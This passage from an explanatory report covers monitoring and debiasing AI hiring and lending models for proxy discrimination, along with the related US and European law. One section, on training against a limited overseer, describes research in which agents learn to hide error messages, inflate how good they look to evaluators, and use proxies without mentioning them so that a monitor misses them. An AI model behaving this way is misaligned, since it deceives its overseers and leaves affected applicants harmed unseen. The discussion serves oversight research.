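*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*.

A toy model with only two activations, both with a spread of 1, shows what the last step does. Suppose the averages are *r*_B = (4, 5) and *r*_W = (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The groups lie at 6.4 and 1.4 along this direction, and the midpoint is 3.9. A new résumé with activations (5, 2) lies at 4.6, slightly on the Black side of the midpoint. The edit moves it back by 0.7, to (4.58, 1.44). The edit puts every résumé at 3.9 along the race direction and leaves whatever the model encodes at right angles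 to it unchanged.

The monitor can use the same quantities for detection. The position ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ indicates which group the model associates with the applicant, even if the file has no name. This is evidence only of what Tschantz calls capacity, since a model can represent someone's race without acting on it. To test whether the model uses this information, the monitor can run it with and without the edit and compare the decisions.

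Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to four models with downloadable weights, including the Mistral model that had shown an 11-point gap. Afterwards, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the bias towards Howard and Morehouse candidates, even though the researchers had found the race direction using other cues. This is the best evidence that the models treated the colleges partly as a sign of race, because a preference for certain colleges that was unrelated to race should have survived the edit.

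The edit had side effects. The table shows each model's change on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its interview rate when the prompt included the realistic company details:

| Model | Change in MMLU score | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 points | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.5 points | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.1 points | 83.1% | 86.7% |
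| Gemma 3 12B | −3.7 points | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias, but that doesn't seem to explain the last row. Raising every group to the level of the most favoured one would lift the average by roughly half the race gap plus half the gender gap. Even if both gaps were 12 points, the average would rise by only about 12 points. The edit probably changed something else about how this model judges résumés.

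The researchers also looked for internal signs of race and gender in models that were writing out their reasoning. Some results suggested that these concepts influenced the decision without appearing in the text, but the researchers caution that they tested few models and could have picked out patterns by chance.

These methods need examples labelled with the attribute, but the examples can all be invented, so nobody has to record a real applicant's race. But a monitor that has the direction can estimate each real applicant's race, which raises the same privacy problem as imputing race from names and addresses. An organisation can reduce the risk by applying the edit automatically and not storing applicants' positions along the direction. The methods also need access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor could not use them on a commercial model such as GPT-4o.

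### When the direction stops working

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success transferring a representation of race between settings. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, short invented profiles of university and job applicants whose names suggested they were White, Black, Latino or Asian.

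They looked for a whole set of directions, called a subspace, and found it by training. The aim was a subspace in which swapping one applicant's values for another's would change the decision just as swapping their names would. If *H*(*t*) holds the activations for the applicant under consideration and *H*(*s*) those for somebody else, the swap is

*H*′ = *P*⊥*H*(*t*) + *PH*(*s*),

where *P* keeps only the part inside the race subspace and *P*⊥ keeps everything outside it. In Gemma, a subspace with 500 of the 2,048 dimensions reproduced the effect of changing the name up to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

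The researchers then replaced each applicant's values in this subspace with the average for all applicants. They measured bias by how much a decision varies when the same profile has names from different groups. The replacement reduced bias by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. Deleting the subspace reduced bias even more for admissions but made Gemma reject every job applicant.

Deleting a subspace found in the admissions task also cut the bias score in hiring from 7.3 to 2.7, though deleting a random subspace cut it to 4.0. The edit failed when the researchers presented the admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of sentences, and Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%, although the applicants were no worse. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, the edit did about as well as overwriting all the activations at that layer with an average, so the subspace contributed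 little. The results for Llama were even weaker.

This doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, who used larger models and a different method, and whose directions, derived from artificial descriptions, also worked on real résumés. But a flat race reading may mean either that the model is ignoring race or that the direction doesn't fit the format of the files. A monitor can first test the direction on some labelled, invented applicants in the same format.

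### The missing experiment

Preliminary searches found no study that tests the same monitor on the same proxy-using policies with and without redaction. The studies above vary the policy's input, the monitor's instructions or the model's internals, but not whether the monitor can see the sensitive attribute.

Most of the parts needed for this test already exist. The policies could be hiring models with planted biases, like the 40 that Arcuschin and colleagues used to test their search for unmentioned influences. Some would favour one group through a proxy such as college, some would be fair, and some would have an equally large bias unrelated to any group. The last kind matters because a monitor might notice that a policy is behaving oddly without realising that it is discriminating. Some of the policies that discriminate should mention the proxy in their reasoning, and others should not.

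The same monitor would then judge every policy from three versions of its records, one complete, one without the sensitive attribute, and one without the attribute or its obvious proxies. The redaction would have to cover the policy's reasoning as well as the applications. In half of the tests the monitor would read a single case, and in the other half it would have several hundred and could count them. The researchers would measure misses and false alarms, and ask the monitor to estimate the gap between the groups. They should also ask it to guess each applicant's group, to find out how much the redaction hid.

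False alarms matter here because redaction might reduce them. A monitor that can see race may be more likely to flag a policy as unfair when a minority applicant does badly. Hiding race could make the monitor more accurate about fair policies, even as it misses more unfair ones.

The same monitor judges every policy in each version, so the researchers could compare the versions with McNemar's test. If redaction made the monitor miss 15 discriminatory policies it had caught with the full records, and catch 5 it had missed, the statistic would be (10 − 1)²/20 = 4.05, which is just significant. About 100 discriminatory policies might therefore be enough to detect a difference of that size.

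The evidence so far suggests that redaction would make little difference when the monitor reads one case and the policy doesn't state its motive. When the monitor reads hundreds of cases, hiding race but not college should mainly make its estimate of the gap between the groups less accurate, as it did in the lending town.

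## Training a policy against an overseer that cannot see the attribute

A monitor that checks a finished policy may miss discrimination, but its mistakes don't change the policy. Those mistakes can matter much more when developers train the policy on the monitor's verdicts, because training reinforces whatever scores well and doesn't correct faults that don't affect the score. Developers of language models routinely train on human verdicts through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a model's outputs and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

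### Looking good to the evaluator

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF produces when the evaluators see only part of what happens. In their model, a policy's actions lead to a sequence of states *s*, and the return *G*(*s*) measures how good that sequence really is by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator never sees *s*. An observation function *O* turns it into something more limited, such as a log file, and different sequences can produce the same log. From the log, the evaluator forms a belief *B* about what happened, and scores the log by the return to expect under that belief:

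G_obs(*s*) = Σ_*s*′ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s*′).

The higher one log scores relative to another, the more likely the evaluator is to prefer it. The training algorithm treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it learns G_obs instead of *G*. The policy then maximises J_obs, its average score as judged by the evaluator, instead of *J*, its average true return.

In one example, an agent installing software can suppress error messages. If the evaluator tends to assume that a log with no messages means the agent never tried the installation, it penalizes a hidden failure less than a visible one, and the agent learns to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the evaluator suspects that an empty log means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to print long logs, even though the evaluator would prefer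 not to read them.

To define these two failures, Lang and colleagues measure how far the evaluator overestimates or underestimates each sequence:

E⁺(*s*) = max(0, G_obs(*s*) − *G*(*s*)), and E⁻(*s*) = max(0, *G*(*s*) − G_obs(*s*)).

The definitions of deceptive inflation and overjustification compare a policy with the one that is truly best. In deceptive inflation, the policy has a higher average overestimate and a higher J_obs. In overjustification, it has a lower average underestimate and a lower *J*, so it gives the evaluator a less pessimistic picture but does a worse job. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

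Their theorem concerns cases where the truly best policy is not among those that look best, and the policy that looks best is not among the truly best. The policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy,

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − *J*.

Switching from the truly best policy to the one that looks best to the overseer raises J_obs and lowers *J*, so the right-hand side rises. The left-hand side must rise by the same amount, so the overestimate grows, the underestimate shrinks, or both.

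The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that training has unlimited comparisons, and that evaluators weigh up everything that could have happened and choose accordingly. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't reason this way, but expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

They also describe an exception, in which an evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its effects would give it the right score on average without seeing anything it did. They call this unrealistic, and it is when the policy is a large language model. It is more realistic when the policy is a simple postcode rule, because an evaluator could calculate the gap between the groups from the rule and a census table.

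### Different gaps, the same reward

Lang and colleagues don't discuss discrimination, so applying their model to the lending town is only an illustration. Suppose the bank can fund 600 loans. The evaluator sees how many loans an agent makes and how many borrowers repay, but not the borrowers' groups or postcodes. By the evaluator's standards, each repaid loan adds one point, and each percentage point of difference between the groups' approval rates subtracts five. Because the evaluator has no information about the groups, it assumes that their approval rates are equal. For simplicity, everyone in the town would repay a loan.

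| Agent | Loans repaid | Gap | True return | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 60% everywhere | 600 | 0 points | 600 | 600 |
| Original lending agent | 600 | 24 points | 480 | 600 |
| Agent in the 40-point world | 600 | 40 points | 400 | 600 |

All three agents earn the same reward, so training does not favor the fair one. A more suspicious evaluator would not help, because one who assumed a 24-point gap would give every agent 480.

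The theorem doesn't cover this tie, because the fair agent is among those that look best. The evaluator overrates the 40-point agent by 200 points, but that agent doesn't score higher than the fair one, so it doesn't meet the definition of deceptive inflation. (The version of the theorem in the paper's appendix leaves out the condition that excludes ties, and these agents are a counterexample to it.)

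The agent that emerges depends on chance and on the model's tendencies before this training. If the model already marked down postcode 1, it can go on doing so. Developers might hope that earlier training has taught it to avoid discrimination. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a similar hope in research on weak-to-strong generalisation, where a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. That approach relies on the stronger model's built-in tendencies to steer it towards the right goal when the feedback doesn't.

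Telling the algorithm what the evaluator can see doesn't always fix the problem either. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback may still fit several different return functions, so the algorithm may again be unable to identify the right one. In the lending case, an evaluator who cared a hundred times as much about the gap would make the same choices. Accounting for the evaluator's limited view did help in Lang and colleagues' small simulations. Standard training found the best policy in none of the four cases, while training that accounted for the limited view found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

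So far, redaction has only removed a pressure against using the proxy. It hasn't created any pressure to use it.

### When the proxy raises the score

That changes if using the proxy improves something the evaluator can see. In another hypothetical town with the same two postcodes, 95% of group A and 85% of group B would repay a loan, so the expected repayment rate is 93% in postcode 0 and 87% in postcode 1. One agent approves 60% of applicants in each postcode. Another approves everyone in postcode 0 and gives the remaining 100 loans to randomly chosen applicants in postcode 1.

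| Agent | Loans repaid (evaluator's score) | Gap | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 540 | 0 points | 540 |
| Postcode 0 first | 552 | 48 points | 312 |

Training now favours the second agent. This is deceptive inflation, because that agent scores higher and the evaluator overrates it by 240 points. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the earlier result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator overrates it, relative to the best policy, by at least as much as it loses in true return. Here the loss is 228 points, and the other 12 of the 240 come from the extra repaid loans.

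When the groups are hidden, training does not balance the 12 extra repaid loans against the gap. A lender might argue that those loans are a good reason to use postcodes, and that may be right if a penalty of five points for each point of the gap is too high.

An evaluator who reads the agent's explanations could mark down any that mention postcodes. The agent can then avoid the penalty either by ignoring postcodes or by using them without mentioning them, and both earn the same score. This training could therefore remove the evidence of proxy use that a monitor most relies on when it cannot see the attribute.

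A policy might also behave differently because it knows its grader can't see race. There seems to be no direct test of this, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) has related evidence on honesty. The researchers gave versions of a model different beliefs about what its grader rewarded. A version from early in reinforcement learning broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A version from later in training was much more sensitive to these beliefs, and broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If fairness works the same way, a policy that behaves well when its grader sees full records might behave worse when those records are redacted.

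Li and colleagues try to restore the missing pressure by adding a monitor that sees everything the agent did. The monitor earns reward for exposing deception, and the agent loses reward for each of the monitor's claims that a separate verifier confirms. They prove that if the verifier is accurate enough and the penalty outweighs what the agent gains from deceiving the evaluator, the only stable outcome is an honest agent and an honest monitor. In experiments with small language models on role-playing, web searches and online shopping, the method reduced deception and improved task success, even when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

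The method would need changes to detect discrimination, because the verifier checks each claim against the record of a single task. The monitor and the verifier would both need large batches of decisions that record each person's group.

### Using the attribute in training but not in decisions

A developer can instead use each person's group during training but withhold it from the finished policy. Training then penalises gaps between groups, while the policy complies with the usual rule against receiving the attribute. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) calls such methods disparate learning processes and traces them to the 2008 paper by Pedreschi and his co-authors.

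Withholding the group achieves nothing if the other features fully reveal it. If a function *g*(*x*) calculates the group from the features *x*, any rule *f*(*x*, group) can be rewritten as *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), which never uses the group column. If the features only partly reveal the group, the policy has to favour people who resemble members of the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

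Lipton and colleagues demonstrate this with 2,000 invented job applicants. Past employers considered only work experience, and men averaged 11 years of it while women averaged 5. The data also include hair length, which is irrelevant to the job but tends to be greater for women. A standard method of this type made men's and women's hiring rates nearly equal by favouring long hair. Several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule, and some long-haired men with less experience were hired instead.

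A linear score based on experience and hair length shows why. In these data, women's hair is on average about 9.7 units longer, and men have on average 6 more years of experience. To give men and women the same average score, each unit of hair must count for 6/9.7 ≈ 0.62 years of experience. A woman with 12 years of experience and 5 units of hair then scores 15.1, less than the 20.4 scored by a man with 8 years and 20 units. This training puts weight on an irrelevant proxy to offset a disadvantage, whereas simply deleting the sensitive attribute can pass an old prejudice on to proxies.

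They found the same pattern in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Real admission rates for men and women were almost equal, so the researchers simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The other features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). In the half of the data set aside for testing, the method changed 43 decisions to rejections. Five of those applicants were women, all of whom had other features more typical of men.

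If a policy may use the group directly, it can set a separate cutoff for each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that this gives the most accurate decisions for any required level of parity. It reverses the closest decisions and keeps the order of candidates within each group. For the master's programme, the hair-length method could raise women's predicted admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6% at most. Separate cutoffs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and about 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with records that the researchers had deliberately biased, so it is a doubtful measure of merit, but the finding about who gains and who loses doesn't depend on it.

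*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the objection to incentives. It points out that such a policy could favour applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. A woman who chose machine learning, which is male-dominated, would then be at a disadvantage for that choice.

Later mathematical work supports the main criticism. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, study the most accurate numerical predictions that have the same distribution in both groups and don't use the group directly. They prove that these predictions depend on a person's features in just two ways, through the expected outcome and through

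Δ(*x*) = Pr(A | *x*)/Pr(A) − Pr(B | *x*)/Pr(B),

which is in effect an estimate of the person's group. In the lending town, Δ is 1.2 for postcode 0 and −1.2 for postcode 1. They also prove that the best such predictor can change the order of people within a group, as happened to the women with short hair.

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when only partial parity is required, the best compromise between accuracy and parity still depends on Δ. In one version, the people whose features reveal their group most clearly get the largest adjustments. According to the paper, guessing each person's group and then applying a correction designed for that group generally fails to make the predictions fair.

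### Removing the proxy's extra weight

The attribute can also help in training even when the groups aren't required to have equal outcomes. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes fitting the model with the attribute included, so that other features don't absorb its effect. When the model makes a decision, it uses the same average value of the attribute for everyone.

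In the earlier hiring example, a year of experience would then be worth 2 points, instead of the 3 it was worth after the developer deleted gender. The lending agent would be fair even if it were trained on the same prejudiced loan officers' files as the original. The model would give postcode no weight and predict a 60% chance of approval for everyone.

This works so well because the officers penalised group B equally in both postcodes. If they had been harsher on group B applicants from postcode 1, some of their prejudice would remain in the weight on postcode. The method also preserves gaps between groups that come from relevant differences, so the men in the hiring example would still do better on average because they have more experience.

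Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, tested this approach on pretrial detention decisions in New York City. They also tested a model that learns only from white defendants and then treats everyone as if they were white. Both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms that exclude race. Yang and Dobbie consider it impractical to remove every feature that correlates with race, because almost all features do.

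Another problem with bail and lending records is that they contain outcomes only for people who were released or approved. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) deal with this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to bail judges in New York. They measure how the features differ between groups among people who would have had the same outcome, and remove those differences before making predictions. This eliminated discrimination by their definition and made the predictions more accurate.

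An auditor can use the same idea to test a finished policy by checking how much a feature's weight changes when the attribute is put back into the analysis. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applied this test to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula flagged none of them, but it overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two analyses as independent when both use the same prices. With a corrected formula, the change was statistically significant for all 34 insurers and large enough to flag 16. The data describe postcodes and use estimates of race, so they don't settle whether any particular insurer discriminated.

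## What the law counts as discrimination by proxy, and who may hold the data to prove it

An auditor can show that a decision depends on a proxy without showing that anyone broke the law. American, European and British law divide discrimination into two main kinds. The first concerns the reason for a decision, and a claimant can sometimes prove it from the rule itself. The second concerns a rule's effect on a group, and proving it usually requires some information about who belongs to the group. Most discrimination by proxy is of the second kind, but the law often limits who may collect information about group membership.

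### Reasons and effects in American law

In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group much more than another without sufficient justification. The idea of disparate impact comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power used high-school diplomas and aptitude tests to decide who could work outside its lowest-paid department, without showing that either predicted performance in those jobs. The Court ruled against the company even though a lower court had found no intent to discriminate.

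The evidence about diplomas came from the 1960 census, which showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The workers therefore didn't need the company's records to show the diploma rule's effect. Someone challenging the lending agent could likewise combine its postcode rule with a census table, if the bank disclosed the rule. This wouldn't work for a vote of 25 weak cues, because no census tabulates the combination.

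In an employment case, the claimant first identifies a practice and shows its disproportionate effect. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by finding an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less harm. The lending agent would probably fail a similar test at the second step, because postcode doesn't predict repayment in that town.

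Swisher argues in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* that the first step works poorly for AI. If a model uses a hundred features, the disparity may come from how they interact, and then a claimant can't point to one feature as the cause. This is less of a problem in employment cases, because since 1991 the statute has let a claimant challenge a whole decision-making process if its elements can't be separated, though the claimant still has to compare the groups.

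A disparate treatment claim needs no such comparison if someone wrote down the motive, but it requires intent, which excludes most proxies. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a state law gave veterans priority for government jobs, and more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. In Tschantz's terms, capacity, use and disparity were all present. The Supreme Court still rejected the constitutional claim for lack of intent, since the legislature had not chosen the preference "because of" its effect on women, even though that effect was foreseeable.

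Swisher points out that an algorithm has no intentions, although the people who build or use it may. It is therefore unclear how a court would treat a hiring agent's chain of thought that gave a candidate's race as a reason for rejection. A judge might accept it as proof that the employer's system sorted people by race, or might ask which person had intended that. A stated motive is one of the few things a monitor can catch without the group column, so the legal value of the monitor's evidence depends partly on which approach courts take.

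### Whether the proxy works because of the attribute

Prince and Schwarcz treat proxy discrimination as a narrower category within disparate impact, in which a feature is useful because of its link with the protected attribute. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* illustrates where they draw the line. On their account, an insurer would commit proxy discrimination if it used membership of a patient support group to predict health costs because members are likely to carry the mutation that causes Huntington's disease. If education widened people's vocabulary and also tended to weaken religious belief, a hiring model that rewarded a wide vocabulary would disadvantage religious applicants. They would count this as ordinary disparate impact, because vocabulary would predict applicants' qualifications through its link with education rather than religion.

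One way to tell the cases apart is to add the protected attribute to the model. Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank that predicts defaults from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they hold. Each feature explains half of the variation in the chance of default. When a statistician adds marital status, both features lose all their predictive power, because divorce accounts for everything they had seemed to explain. They were proxies for marital status, which US lenders may not use to refuse a loan.

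This is the same idea as the test that Huang and Hooker applied to car insurers, and it has the same requirement, since nobody could run it without knowing borrowers' marital status. In practice, Prince and Schwarcz's category is harder to prove than ordinary disparate impact, because proving it also requires data on who repaid, in addition to data on groups and decisions.

Fagan then supposes that military service, which is unrelated to marital status in the example, predicts default equally well. The bank should then switch to it. More generally, Fagan would require a lender to drop a proxy whenever doing so does not reduce accuracy, and suggests that lawmakers could cap the total power of a model's proxies where the loss of accuracy would be small. Claimants would have to search for the better model, since a lender has little incentive to look hard for one. Fagan adds the important condition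 that claimants must have access to data for testing.

### Proxies after the Harvard ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down admissions programmes that took applicants' race into account. The majority also warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Fagan observes that this applies to proxies whether they are used to favour a racial group or to disfavour it. A university might use postcodes, high schools and parents' income to admit more students from minorities. It might also mark down some combination of high test scores and volunteering in order to admit fewer East Asian students. On Fagan's reading, leaving race off the application form does not make either method lawful.

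Universities can still recruit by income or by whether an applicant speaks several languages, though both correlate with race. They may also consider what an applicant has written about how race has affected their life. Correlation with race alone therefore doesn't make a criterion unlawful, and a court has to work out what the university intended. Admissions statistics can support an inference about intent but can rarely settle it.

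The ruling concerns admissions decisions and doesn't forbid anyone to measure outcomes by race, but acting on the measurement can be risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. A cautious employer could conclude that it is safer not to measure outcomes by race. A developer who used race in training to narrow a racial gap in outcomes, as in the methods Lipton and colleagues studied, might face a similar challenge.

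### Three lawsuits over algorithms

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software. He was rejected every time, sometimes at two in the morning. Swisher reports in a 2026 essay that the court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but that his disparate impact claims were still pending. In May 2025 the court certified a collective action, which other applicants can join.

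Mobley knows only what happened to him, but a disparate impact claim requires comparing many applicants by race, age or disability. Even Workday's files may not contain those details. In the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Age should be easier to establish, because most résumés contain dates.

The claimants in *Huskey v. State Farm* used a survey to make up for missing records. They allege that the insurer's automated claims-processing tools put Black homeowners at a disadvantage, and they cite a survey that asked about 800 State Farm customers about their race and their experiences with claims. In September 2023 the court let one disparate impact claim proceed under the Fair Housing Act and dismissed two others, which the claimants were free to refile. A survey like this can reveal a disparity without the company's help,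 but the claimants need the company's own records to find out whether an algorithm caused it.

A third case, *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, began in August 2025 and is more directly about proxies. Harper alleges that the company's hiring software screened out African American applicants by using their schools, past jobs and postcodes.

Swisher thinks existing doctrine is inadequate for such cases and proposes a numerical test. A model's classifications would be presumed discriminatory if their mutual information with a protected attribute exceeded a set threshold. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The test applies to the whole system, so a claimant wouldn't have to isolate a feature.

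Choosing the threshold would be difficult. The lending agent's decisions share about 0.04 bits of information with applicants' groups, where 1 bit would identify every applicant's group. A lender that approved 2% of group A and 1% of group B would score about 0.001 bits, even though it approved group B half as often as group A. Any threshold low enough to catch this second lender would also flag many small differences elsewhere. The test also still requires data on each person's group.

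### Criteria that belong to one group

European and British law call the two kinds direct and indirect discrimination. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, but it generally can't justify direct discrimination this way. Direct discrimination doesn't require intent, so it is broader than disparate treatment in the United States.

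The leading case on proxies is *Dekker*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 1990. A Dutch training centre refused to hire Elisabeth Dekker because she was pregnant. All the candidates for the job were women, so comparing hiring rates for men and women would have shown nothing. The Court held that the refusal was still direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job on the ground of pregnancy.

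The US Supreme Court had reasoned the other way in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976). It found no sex discrimination in a company benefit plan that excluded pregnancy, because the people who weren't pregnant included women as well as men. Congress overrode that decision by statute two years later.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* applies the reasoning in *Dekker* to algorithms, using Tschantz's distinction between capacity and use. A claimant would have to show that a model contains a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute, and that the criterion had a significant influence on a worse outcome for the claimant. It need not have been the main influence.

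Courts disagree about how closely a criterion must match the protected attribute. British judges look for an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The only people who lost out because of the difference were men aged 60 to 64, so this was direct discrimination even though most men were unaffected.

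The EU court is somewhat more flexible. In *WABE*, it held that a workplace ban on all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. But it said that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, since some religions require them. Such signs don't correspond exactly to religion, because some people might wear them for political reasons. However, in *Jyske Finans*, where a Danish finance company had asked a customer born outside the EU for extra identification, the court refused to treat country of birth as a direct stand-in for ethnic origin.

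The lending agent's rule would not meet the British test of exact correspondence, because only 60 of the 300 applicants it refuses in postcode 1 belong to group A. Even the vote of 101 weak cues, which identifies people's groups 98% of the time, would not meet it. Statistical proxies like these generally fall under the rules on indirect discrimination, which allow the bank to try to justify them.

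A combination of features may still qualify. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* gives the example of a school that used to admit only boys and later became mixed. Having attended the school reveals little about someone's sex on its own, but anyone who attended and is above a certain age must be a man, because all the older former pupils are men. A model could learn such a pattern without its developers noticing. Courts have yet to decide how complicated a combination they would accept.

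A claimant doesn't need group data to show that only women are refused work for being pregnant. Finding a less obvious link requires data on the attribute, though it can come from another source. The paper uses the US census data in which Sharma's test flagged "husband" and "wife" as proxies for sex, and describes that link as almost certainly close enough. The same data include 23 people from Laos, all recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. A court would find that link less convincing, because the number is small and people from one country can have different ethnic origins.

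Direct discrimination can also occur when a protected attribute influences a decision-maker's thinking, even unconsciously. Judges have inferred this influence from the facts of particular cases, and *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* finds no clear test that would apply to a machine. The legal weight of evidence from a model's chain of thought is therefore uncertain in Europe as well as in the United States.

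Indirect discrimination depends much more on comparisons between groups. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered an exam that civil servants had to pass for promotion. Older candidates and those from ethnic minorities passed less often, and nobody knew why. The Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain why. This helps anyone challenging an opaque model, but the claim was possible only because pass rates for each group were available. EU law lets countries accept other kinds of proof, so a claimant can sometimes rely on common knowledge about whom a rule will affect. That would be enough to challenge a ban on headscarves, but probably not a credit score.

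The table applies these rules to some typical cases:

| What the evidence shows | United States | EU and Britain | Does the claimant need group data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers chose postcodes in order to exclude group B | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination | No |
| An employer's software rejects pregnant applicants | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination | No |
| A model penalises a combination of features that only one group can have | Disparate impact, unless someone chose it for that reason | Possibly direct discrimination | Usually, to discover the link |
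| The lending agent uses postcodes and produces a 24-point gap | Disparate impact | Indirect discrimination | Yes, though a census may be enough if the rule is known |

### Who may ask American borrowers about race

US credit law makes this data hard to obtain in an area where it would be especially useful. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex, except when lenders are testing their own compliance with the law. For mortgages, however, lenders must ask. That is why so much research on imputing these attributes uses mortgage records, where estimates can be checked against the recorded answers.

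The restriction is understandable, because when Congress passed the Act in 1974, a loan officer read each application and an answer about race could easily affect the decision. A ban on asking keeps that information from the policy, but if nobody else in the organisation may ask either, it also keeps it from the monitor.

Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies, by executive order, to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The order can't remove disparate impact from employment law, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Its position in credit law is weaker because it has rested largely on regulators' own rules, which an administration can rewrite.

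The attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, replied in September 2026 with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They accuse the federal government of falsely calling these protections illegal and say that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite laws that Congress has passed. They also argue that examining a policy's effects can expose well-disguised intentional discrimination, and they recommend that organisations collect data as one way to check that their practices are fair.

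The guidance is a statement by officials on one side of a political dispute and creates no new rights or duties, but it confirms that companies in those states still face a risk of disparate impact claims. The states and private claimants may lack the federal regulators' routine access to lenders. An examiner can inspect loan files and estimate borrowers' race before anyone has complained, whereas a private claimant usually has to file a lawsuit first and must already have some reason to suspect a disparity for the suit to survive its early stages.

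### Europe's ban on processing sensitive data

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data that identify a person. Sex and age are not among them, although discrimination law protects both. A European bank can therefore compare its decisions about men and women under the ordinary data protection rules, but needs an exception to do the same for ethnic groups.

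Imputing a sensitive attribute instead of collecting it doesn't avoid the prohibition in Article 9 of the GDPR. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, points out that the article covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, and that the Court of Justice has read this to include information that reveals it only indirectly. A postcode can therefore become sensitive data once a bank uses it to infer someone's ethnicity. The resulting estimate is also sensitive, even if it is wrong.

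Some legal scholars worry that this reading would make almost everything sensitive, and they would add conditions, such as whether the organisation intends to draw the inference or how reliable the inference is. Papageorgiou notes that an auditor who imputes ethnicity to check for bias clearly intends to, so the first condition wouldn't exempt the auditor. Under the second, oddly, better estimates would bring stricter rules. Either way, a European monitor that applied the American method to surnames and addresses would need a legal exception.

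Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider is an organisation that develops a system or puts its name on it, and a deployer is one that uses the system, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring model. High-risk systems include many that make decisions about jobs and credit.

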